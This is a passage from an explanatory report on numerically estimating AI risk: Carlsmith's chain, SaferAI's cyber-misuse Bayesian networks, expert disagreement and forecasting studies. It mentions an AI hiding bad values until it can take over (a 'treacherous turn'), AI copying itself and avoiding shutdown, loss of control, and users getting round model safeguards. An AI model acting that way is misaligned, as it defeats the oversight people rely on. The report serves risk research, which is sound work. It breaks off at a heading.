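Meyer did not test AMTAIR's accuracy systematically. The closest he came was having two people, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, independently extract a network by hand from another paper, on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk. They agreed almost completely on the main variables and links, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR needed less than two minutes. The exercise suggests that people can recover the structure of an argument more reliably than its probabilities. Meyer reports no score comparing AMTAIR's output with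 theirs, so the exercise doesn't show how often AMTAIR gets either the structure or the probabilities right.

In his *Discussion*, Meyer accepts that the system can miss connections that an author leaves implicit, but he argues that the realistic alternative is usually no formal model at all, and that a person can correct a rough draft. That is a good argument for using the system to produce drafts, but a much weaker one for using it to compare hundreds of unchecked networks, where its speed would be most valuable. Meyer also proposed testing the system on contradictory, circular and deceptive texts to see how it fails, but he hadn't yet done so.

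### Does a chain count only one route?

A chain gives the probability of one route to an outcome, while the outcome may have several. Carlsmith's figure leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example, and societies that AI destabilises without any system seeking power. Suppose there were three other routes, each with a probability of 3% and all independent. The total risk would be 1 − (0.949 × 0.97³), or about 13%, rather than 5%. (A separate criticism, the "multiple-stage fallacy", is that people give numbers that are too low when they split an event into many steps.)

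Carlsmith says at the start of his report that he is examining one specific worry and that there are others, so it is fair for the report not to cover every route. But it is a mistake to quote his 5% estimate as the total risk from AI.

A modeller can also define the steps so broadly that every route must include them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of a series of events and acknowledges that such forecasts can miss parallel paths. It argues that the steps about hardware are hard to avoid because any such AI built by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductors powered by electricity. The same framework gives about 41% for 2100, partly because the probability of inventing the necessary algorithms rises from 60% to 85%. The method can therefore produce high estimates as well as low ones, though its list of steps may still leave out some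 routes.

Soares and others prefer to use a chain of successes, because they think catastrophe will happen by default unless several things all go right. If survival needed six successes, each with a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the risk would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. But this chain can also leave out routes to survival. Humanity might fail at one of the six and survive for a reason not on the list, as people have often muddled through earlier dangers. Omitting such routes tends to make the estimated risk too high, whereas omitting routes to catastrophe from a chain of failures tends to make it too low.

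The Analytica model's developers suggested building both kinds and comparing them. They also suggested a shorter chain with only three questions: when powerful AI will arrive, how likely it is to be misaligned, and how likely a misaligned system is to take over. A shorter chain has fewer places where a route to loss of control could be left out, but each answer is a broader judgment, closer to the single overall guess that the chain was meant to replace.

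## How are AI misuse scenarios turned into numbers with Bayesian networks?

AI misuse is harder to lay out as a single chain than Carlsmith's argument is. Whether a cyberattack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill, the AI system the attacker can use and the target's defences, and none of these leads to the next. A Bayesian network can represent all of them at once. It is a graph in which each variable is a node, arrows run into a node from the variables that directly influence it (its parents), and each node has a table of its probabilities given the values of its parents.

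### A network with three variables

Here is a small network with invented numbers, in which two causes each have an arrow to one outcome. The attacker has a capable AI system with probability 0.3. The target's defences are weak with probability 0.4, whether or not the attacker has AI. The third node has this table:

| Capable AI | Weak defences | Probability that the attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
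| yes | yes | 0.40 |
| yes | no | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.20 |
| no | no | 0.02 |

The overall probability of success is the sum over the four rows, each weighted by how likely it is:

(0.3 × 0.4 × 0.40) + (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.30) + (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.20) + (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.02) = 0.166

If the attack succeeds, the probability that the attacker had AI rises from 0.3 to 0.61, because the two rows with AI contribute 0.102 of the 0.166 probability of success (0.102 / 0.166 = 0.61). If investigators then find that the defences were weak, the probability that the attacker had AI falls to 0.46, because weak defences partly explain the success. Software can do the same calculation for networks with dozens of nodes, revising the probabilities in the rest of the network when an analyst enters a new test result or incident.

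Filling in the tables is harder. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and an expert who spent two minutes on each would need 34 hours for that one node. If the parents had three states each, there would be 59,049 rows.

The noisy-OR rule is a common shortcut that needs only one number per parent. The expert gives the probability pⱼ that each cause would produce the effect on its own. The rule assumes that the causes act independently, so the effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

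P(effect) = 1 − Π (1 − pⱼ), multiplying over the causes that are present

If three causes would each produce an effect alone with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, noisy-OR gives the effect a probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.50 when all three are present and 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37 when the second is absent. For ten causes that are each either present or absent, an expert has to estimate ten probabilities instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. Noisy-OR is a poor choice for causes that only work together. If skill alone and AI alone would each give an attacker a 5% chance of success, it gives about 10% for the two combined, even if the expert thinks a skilled attacker with AI would usually succeed.

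Modellers normally add one more number, the leak, to cover causes that aren't in the model. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity in SaferAI's models. They don't claim to have included every route to a successful attack, but setting it to zero amounts to assuming that the missing ones are impossible.

Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, because the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1. Suppose a race between two developers encourages hurried testing, and hurried testing encourages the race. An expert might give a race a probability of 0.9 if testing is hurried and 0.1 if it isn't, and give hurried testing a probability of 0.9 if there is a race and 0.1 if there isn't. A network calculates the probability of each combination by multiplying entries from its probability tables. For the four combinations here, the results are 0.81, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.81, which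 add up to 1.64. The usual solution is to repeat the variables for different dates. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible for attackers and defenders who react to each other, but each added date means more numbers to estimate and more uncertainty.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI published a general method for modelling AI misuse and a companion paper that applied it to cyberattacks. The method estimates the average damage a type of attack does in a year:

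annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the four numbers to 60, 24, 8% and $500,000, the expected damage becomes $57.6 million. The total nearly triples even though none of the four numbers doubles. The difference between the two totals, $37.6 million, is the uplift due to AI.

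The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its actor, target and method, which in their example gives 560 combinations. They keep combinations that have been common in the past and drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets. For the cyber models, they also dropped scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. This saved effort but made them likely to find uplift in most of the remaining scenarios.

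In the second step, the analysts build a model of each scenario. They divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network. A tactic becomes a node only if failing at it would end the attack. The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so an AND gate joins them. If a stage has alternative routes and the attacker can try them all, an OR gate joins the routes. If trying one route rules out the others, the probability of success at that stage is that of the chosen route.

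(The general formula that Murray and colleagues print for stages that must all succeed contains a slip. A stage that hasn't happened contributes a factor of 1 rather than 0, so an attacker who had completed no stages would be certain to succeed. The cyber models multiply the probabilities of all the stages, so their results shouldn't be affected.)

The analysts also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow stages are easier to match with a test of what an AI system can do. But an expert asked about a broad stage can draw on what she knows about how often attackers get through, including by routes nobody has listed. Experts asked about narrow stages may also imagine different attacks, so their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

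The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the four factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI. SaferAI took these numbers from government agencies, police, security companies and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. The data are poor because attackers seldom report their failures and victims often hide their losses. One expert reviewed each baseline model. To test the process, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the test involved only one person, and planted errors may be easier to spot than honest ones. Jackson and colleagues also expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers use it routinely, which would make baselines harder to estimate.

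In the fourth step, the analysts choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities that stand in for what AI can do. SaferAI considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The method requires ranking each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, SaferAI used the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. BountyBench has no such measure, so SaferAI had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and had an expert check part of the result.

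The fifth step connects the indicators to the model. Experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and that the attackers have full use of the system, then estimate each factor. If they estimate that one stage succeeds 20% of the time without AI, 25% with an AI that can solve the second task and 40% with one that can solve the fourth, an analyst can interpolate a success rate of about 32% for an AI that has reached the third. Murray and some of the same colleagues tried this on a small scale earlier in 2025 in *Mapping AI benchmark data to quantitative risk estimates through expert elicitation*, which linked Cybench scores to a single risk factor. The December models extend the method to every factor that AI might plausibly change.

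The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst turns each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It does this many times. Because each run uses only one expert's distributions, it can't combine one person's optimism with another's pessimism, which the Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument could do.

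The resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack costing $200 million happens about once in ten years. The average is $20 million a year, so the simulation gives a narrow range around that figure, even though the damage would be zero in most years and $200 million in a year with an attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare and very costly attacks need separate modelling, which is an important limitation for anyone who wants to apply the method to catastrophes.

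### What the nine cyber models found

SaferAI built nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5). It used human experts for one of them, ransomware against small companies, and depended on simulated experts for the rest. The "current AI" in these results is that of October 2025:

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected damage with current AI, compared with the baseline |
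| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing (fraudulent messages) | 1 | Higher, with the largest rise |
| Data theft | 2 | Higher |
| Sale of stolen logins | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

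Murray and colleagues express each result as a ratio to the baseline, with an interval that covers the middle half of the simulated values. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The intervals generally widen as AI becomes more capable. In the scenario with human estimates, a few very high values pull the average above the whole interval, so more than three quarters of the simulated values are below average.

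The two falls in damage are surprising. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which may be true. But Murray and colleagues also found a less interesting cause. For quantities such as damage per attack, the method fits a curve whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Expected damage can fall even when a simulated expert thinks AI makes the typical attack more damaging. For example, a baseline with a lowest value of $10,000, a best guess of $40,000 and a highest value of $310,000 has a mean of $80,000. If the expert thinks AI raises the best guess to $44,000 but gives a narrower range, from $20,000 to $80,000, the mean falls to $46,000. The simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way, so the results could also understate the uplift in the scenarios where expected damage rose.

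The rise for phishing, the largest result, needs caution for a different reason. According to the simulated experts, AI can already write personalised messages and collect information about the recipients, which is plausible. But the skill that matters most in this scenario is deceiving people, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests it, so the benchmarks are weak indicators of that skill.

To find which factors drove the changes, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. When factors multiply, each one's share of the increase is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the sum of the logarithms. In the earlier example, where damage rose from $20 million to $57.6 million, the multipliers were 1.2, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.25. The higher success rate accounts for about 44% of the rise, the higher damage per attack for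 21%, and the other two factors for 17% each.

No factor dominated in all nine models. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor, partly because the simulated experts thought that attackers who tried more often would run into limits on infrastructure and attract police attention. AI seemed to help most with the attack stages of getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

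SaferAI built pairs of models to test whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets. In the ransomware models, more groups attacked small companies as AI improved, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. In the infrastructure models, the number of groups attacking large facilities grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grew more slowly. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from simulated experts.

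The models also assume that attackers can use an AI system without restrictions. Murray and colleagues defend this by arguing that people can still get around the safeguards on leading models, but they suggest adding a probability of access later. In the earlier example, if only 30% of the activity used unrestricted AI, the expected damage would be (0.3 × 57.6) + (0.7 × 20), or about $31 million instead of $57.6 million.

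The benchmark scores behind "current AI" are out of date in late 2026. They were 55% on Cybench, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and a straight line from there through the 2025 score would pass 85% by October 2026. SaferAI also ran every risk model for an AI that could solve all the tasks. That version probably fits the present better, at least for the factors tied to Cybench, and it gave much higher damage than the 2025 version. For sabotage of large infrastructure, for example, the simulated experts estimated that AI in 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

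SaferAI wanted risk models that would stay useful as AI improves. They do so until AI systems solve the hardest task in the benchmark, because a fully solved benchmark can't measure further progress. After that, someone has to find a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

### A network for a threshold

SaferAI's models describe attackers in detail and mostly hold defences constant, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the University of California, Berkeley, includes defence in the network. It starts with a risk threshold, the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and works backwards to the variables that determine whether AI has crossed it.

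Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes how attackers operate. AI crosses it if the threat changes rapidly or dramatically, or if attackers outpace defenders, which is judged by how easily defenders can block attacks and recover from them. In their phishing example, one node is the increase in phishing volume due to AI, and it has four possible states. The probabilities of these states might depend on how easily criminals can get suitable AI tools and how well email filters work. The final node could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

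An invented example shows how including defences changes the risk estimate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new AI system is highly capable at phishing and a 50% chance that most organisations have strong filters. The probability of an intolerable outcome is 0.4 with a capable system and weak filters, 0.02 with a less capable system and strong filters, and 0.1 in the other two cases. The overall probability is 0.17. If tests show that the system is highly capable, it rises to 0.25. If organisations then all install strong filters, it falls to 0.1. A rule based only on capability would give the same result before and after the filters were installed, because the AI system has not changed.

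The network can also combine experts' opinions with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an opinion as a number of past observations. If an expert estimates that phishing succeeds 20% of the time, and her confidence gives that estimate the weight of 20 observations, her opinion counts as 4 successes and 16 failures. If a field study then finds 12 successes in 30 attempts, the new estimate is (4 + 12) / (20 + 30) = 32%. With a weight of only 5 observations, it would be 37%, which is closer to the study's 40%. The weight matters most when data are scarce, as they usually are for AI-assisted attacks.

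Analysts have used Bayesian networks for rare accidents, including ship collisions and fires that spread from one part of a chemical plant to another. They could work backwards through the AI misuse network from an intolerable outcome to its most likely causes, or change one node at a time to see which defence helps most. SaferAI's models can't be used to answer every such question because they omit some of the probabilities needed to work out, for example, how likely one stage is to succeed given success at another.

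Jackson and colleagues propose such a network and admit that their sample threshold has some of the vagueness they criticise in AI companies' thresholds. It remains vague even when "a dramatic shift in the threat" is divided into four states, because experts still need to agree on where one state ends and the next begins. The network also produces a different kind of number from SaferAI's. A 10% chance of crossing a threshold can't be compared with $57.6 million of expected damage unless someone specifies how much harm to expect once the threshold is crossed.

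### Bands and costs

The probabilistic risk assessment for AI by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapts methods from nuclear engineering but avoids exact probabilities. As Jackson and colleagues describe it in their workshop paper, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a list of familiar attacks. For each, they ask what harm could follow if the system is good at something and what could follow if it is bad at it. They trace the paths from the system to the harm and back again, and enter the results on a report card.

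Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto's team gets the likelihood of a scenario by multiplying the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. This closely resembles the toy model at the start of this report. But the assessors only place the likelihood in a broad band, and they do the same for the severity of the harm, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic. Together, the two bands determine which of ten risk levels the scenario gets.

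If each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, probabilities of 2% and 8% fall in the same band, so two assessors who disagree by a factor of four can record the same answer. That seems appropriate when nobody has good evidence for either figure. But a safety measure could cut the risk from 8% to 2% without changing its band, while a trivial change from 10.1% to 9.9% would move it down one. Bands also become uninformative when assessors multiply them. If each of the three probabilities is known only to lie between 10% and 100%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

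Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) measured costs instead. They studied more than 12,000 real incidents, looked for the stages that use at least a tenth of an attacker's total resources, and asked how much AI would reduce the cost of each. Cost is a natural measure when the attackers are criminals who want to make money. Murray and colleagues preferred probabilities because they are easier to combine and can describe any kind of risk, whereas a cost has to combine time, money and skill in one figure.

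### Biological weapons and loss of control

SaferAI intends its method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too, but all nine of its published models are about cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that these other fields have no shared catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK. Each team that models them has to invent its own steps, which makes the results hard to compare.

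Some quantitative estimates exist for biological risks. Murray and colleagues cite 2025 work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who start from hypothetical test results. For one question, they suppose that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimate how much this would increase the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The increase depends heavily on how many people would want to carry out such an attack, which no test of an AI system can measure.

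The historical record at least puts an upper limit on the baseline probability. If a type of attack has a constant yearly probability and hasn't happened in 30 years, that probability is unlikely to be above about 10%, because at 10% there would be only a 4% chance of going 30 years without an attack. This is a loose limit for an event that might kill millions of people. It also applies only to the period before AI could help attackers, so it can't be used to estimate uplift.

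SaferAI's method suits loss of control less well than misuse, because without advanced AI there would be no such risk to use as a baseline. An analyst would have to estimate the probability of loss of control directly, not the increase in it. The actor would also be the AI system itself, so the number of actors would depend on how many copies are running and how many of them have harmful goals. For this risk, Carlsmith's chain is still a more developed source of numbers than SaferAI's networks.

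## Can a model show what experts disagree about?

Two people who disagree about AI risk can each put their own numbers into the same model. An analyst can then swap their answers one at a time to see which swap closes most of the gap between their overall estimates. This works for disagreements about inputs, but if someone thinks the model lacks a stage or has an arrow pointing the wrong way, no choice of inputs can express that view. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises of the AI risk debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Factual premises mostly become inputs, and causal ones become structure. People can also agree on every input but reach different answers because they define terms differently. For example, they could agree on the chance that humanity loses control of AI but not on whether that would in itself be a catastrophe.

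### Bostrom and Goertzel on one fault tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used a simplified version of Barrett and Baum's fault tree to compare two well-known writers on the subject. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, later criticised its main arguments. They disagree on three points:

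- Deception: Bostrom thinks an AI with bad values might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, which he calls a "treacherous turn". Goertzel thinks it would give itself away before it had learned to lie convincingly.
- Teaching values: Bostrom thinks it is very hard to give an AI human values. Goertzel thinks it is harder than teaching most other concepts, but not extraordinarily hard.
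- Changing values: Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because its future self will pursue them only if it still holds them. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, which might be ones that humans can accept.

Each point corresponds to one condition in the tree, and all the conditions have to hold for a catastrophe:

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Ratio |
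| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5.1 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives the fivefold gap between the totals. On a logarithmic scale, teaching values accounts for half of the gap, changing values for 39% and deception for 11%. The table doesn't show that deception matters little to Bostrom and Goertzel themselves, because neither supplied the numbers, though Goertzel commented on a draft of the paper. Baum and colleagues inferred the numbers from published arguments, and allowed deception a difference of only 0.1 because they considered it just one of several influences on containment.

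They also set the probabilities of the tree's other three conditions to 1 for convenience, although they thought it far from certain that anyone would build a self-improving AI. Both totals are therefore probably too high. Weighting the two men's answers by how convincing they found each argument gave a combined risk of 25%, and equal weights gave 26%. They offered all these figures as illustrations.

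The comparison is more useful for a practical dispute. Bostrom has proposed a single project whose scientists are cut off from the outside world, while Goertzel thinks an AI would be safer if it developed in contact with people. Isolation should make containment easier, but it may also give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. On Bostrom's numbers, the chance of unsafe goals is already 0.9, so isolation can add at most 0.1. Even if it rose to 1, the total risk would fall if isolation cut the chance of failed containment from 0.6 to below 0.54. On Goertzel's numbers, isolation could raise the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to as much as 1, so it might more than double the total risk.

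But the tree leaves out part of Goertzel's view. Baum and colleagues point out that if superintelligent minds converge on shared values, an AI that starts with good values might drift away from them. Their tree has no path for this, because every path to catastrophe requires that people failed to make the AI's goals safe in the first place. With Goertzel's numbers and an invented 0.1 chance of harmful drift, the missing path would add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03 to his total of 0.10, so he could accept every number in his column and still reject the total.

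*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* observes that people who disagree often see the world differently, and that it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build one from scratch. A shared tree can serve as the flawed model if the experts can correct it.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, starts without a fixed tree. It asks each expert which future events would change her estimate of the risk. The result is a conditional tree, a simple kind of Bayesian network in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely. The events don't have to be causes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews of about an hour with 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. A typical interview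 had these steps:

1. The interviewee gives a probability for the "ultimate question", which was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.
2. She thinks of events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that are at least 10% likely and that would raise her probability a lot.
3. She picks the best one and says what her probability would be if it happened.
4. Assuming that it has happened, she does the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

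A team of writers then turned the events into 75 questions with exact criteria. One is whether AI systems will take away people's ordinary freedoms by 2030. It resolves as "yes" if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

### The value of a question

A good question needs an answer that is both uncertain and relevant. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a probability of 0.10 and a warning signal a probability of 0.30, and would raise her estimate to 0.25 if she saw the signal. Her overall probability has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

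P(catastrophe) = P(signal) × P(catastrophe given signal) + P(no signal) × P(catastrophe given no signal)

0.10 = (0.30 × 0.25) + (0.70 × P(catastrophe given no signal))

Her probability without the signal is therefore 0.025 / 0.70, or about 0.036. She would move up by 15 percentage points with the signal and down by 6.4 without it, so her average shift in either direction is (0.30 × 15) + (0.70 × 6.4) = 9 percentage points. Upward and downward shifts contribute 4.5 points each. They always balance, because if she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

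The same equation can also show that a forecaster's answers are incoherent. If she had given the signal a probability of 0.50 and kept her other two answers, they would imply a 0.125 probability that the signal and the catastrophe both occur. That is more than the 0.10 she gives catastrophe overall, so her probability of catastrophe without the signal would have to be −0.05. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to detect this mistake and prompt forecasters to revise their answers. They report that forecasters often made this mistake at first.

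The institute doesn't score questions by the expected shift in percentage points, because people who start near zero can move only a few points downwards and seldom expect to move far upwards. It measures each change from an old probability p to a new one q as

KL = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cooke's classical model also uses to compare observed and expected shares. The institute averages it over the two possible answers, then divides by the maximum, which is how much someone with the same starting probability would learn on average from being told whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the average is 0.0485 and the maximum is 0.325, so the question would remove about 15% of her uncertainty.

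### How good were the questions?

Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and then spent longer on a shortlist. They also rated popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those due to resolve from 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

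The comparison favours the interview questions because McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the shortlist for having scored well in the quick round, partly with the same eight people, whereas they chose the popular questions for their number of users. They also added two interview questions at random from the lower half, which scored 0.26%, about the same as the best popular questions, and 0.02%, near the bottom. The advantage may therefore come as much from the filtering as from the interviews, although forecasting sites could also filter their questions.

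A single person can also dominate the averages. The question about ordinary freedoms scored 3.6%, the highest for 2030. One superforecaster gave the event a probability of only 0.5% but would raise his estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. His expected shift is only a tenth of a percentage point, yet on the institute's scale the question removes 25% of his uncertainty. Without him, the question's average score would be about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold.

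Eleven experts, who gave extinction an average probability of 17% against the superforecasters' 0.25%, rated some of the same questions. These are the average shares of uncertainty that four of them would remove:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes away ordinary freedoms, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
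| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned with human aims, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

In the last row, the same event would move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. If nobody had built a capable, aligned AI by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that nobody had built highly capable AI at all.

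Only four to six experts answered each question, so these patterns could be noise. The shortlist may also have missed the questions that experts would have valued most. During the filtering, the institute asked colleagues who knew the concerned experts well to stand in for them, but the colleagues' rankings of the 2030 questions were roughly the reverse of the experts' own. For 2030, the experts ranked one of the two randomly included questions second.

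Most of these ratings cover one event at a time. To build a full tree, seven superforecasters also gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events. They would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by about 11 if all four happened, and by 0.3 if none did. Their average starting estimate was now 0.94%, because two of them had raised theirs fourfold since the earlier survey. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether those two changed their minds because of events in the intervening months or because of the exercise itself, which would mean that building the tree had altered the estimates it was meant to explain.

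The institute has since posted four of the most informative questions publicly in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), pairing each with the question about extinction. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can check whether people change their estimates as they said they would.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute brought people from the two camps together to look for the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that might settle the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

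The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

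One of the best near-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, would worry more if this happened, and the concerned would worry less if it didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

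A near-term question can be very informative to both sides without bringing them closer on average. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give a signal a probability of 0.5. If the signal occurred, the concerned person would move to 36% and the sceptic to 1.5%. If it didn't, they would move to 4% and 0.5%. The gap between them, initially 19 points, would become either 34.5 or 3.5 points, which still averages 19.

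The average gap usually shrinks only if the two disagree about how likely the signal is. Suppose they still start at 20% and 1%. She gives the signal a probability of 0.8 and would move to 24% if it appears and 4% if it doesn't, while he gives it 0.2 and would move to 3% or 0.5%. If the true chance is 0.5, the average gap falls from 19 points to 12.25, because either outcome would surprise one of them. In an earlier tournament run by the institute's researchers, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction, which helps explain why near-term questions did so little to narrow the gap here.

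Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the other side's case. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing every human would still be difficult, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

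The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, for a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Much of their dispute about this century is therefore about timing, and a model that estimates risk only up to 2100 would overstate their disagreement.

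Some of the remaining disagreement is hard to put into any model. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned also gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, so they would probably trust a long chain of premises more than the sceptics would, whatever numbers it contained. People in both groups said they would change their estimates if their peers did. This may be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it makes agreement within a group weaker evidence.

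The two projects had similar results on which questions each camp finds informative. The concerned mostly chose questions about alignment, and the sceptics chose ones about visible harm, lethal technology and power-seeking. But the projects aren't independent, because all eight superforecasters who rated the conditional-tree questions had already taken part in the collaboration, and the experts came from its list of candidates.

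Scholars in other fields also often change their minds slightly when they work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Conditional questions in the newer panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's 2026 figures for a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% after slow progress to 2030 and 10% after rapid progress. Someone who accepted these figures and considered the two cases equally likely and the only possibilities would start at 6% and expect to move by 4 points on learning the pace of progress. On the institute's scale, that would remove about 7% of her uncertainty, roughly twice the superforecasters' average for the best 2030 question in the conditional trees. Participants in the adversarial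 collaboration had found progress in many particular AI capabilities much less informative, perhaps because progress in any single capability is weak evidence of the overall pace.

This calculation needs scenarios that cover every case without overlapping. The panel's real survey has three scenarios, including a moderate one. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected to a summary that gave slow progress a 28% chance. The experts had judged how likely each scenario was to match reality best, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. These probabilities can add up to 100% because one of the three scenarios has to come closest. They can be used to weight the conditional risks only if the experts who estimated those risks also imagined a world that resembles the scenario but need not fit its whole description.

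## What happens when variables depend on each other in ways the model omits?

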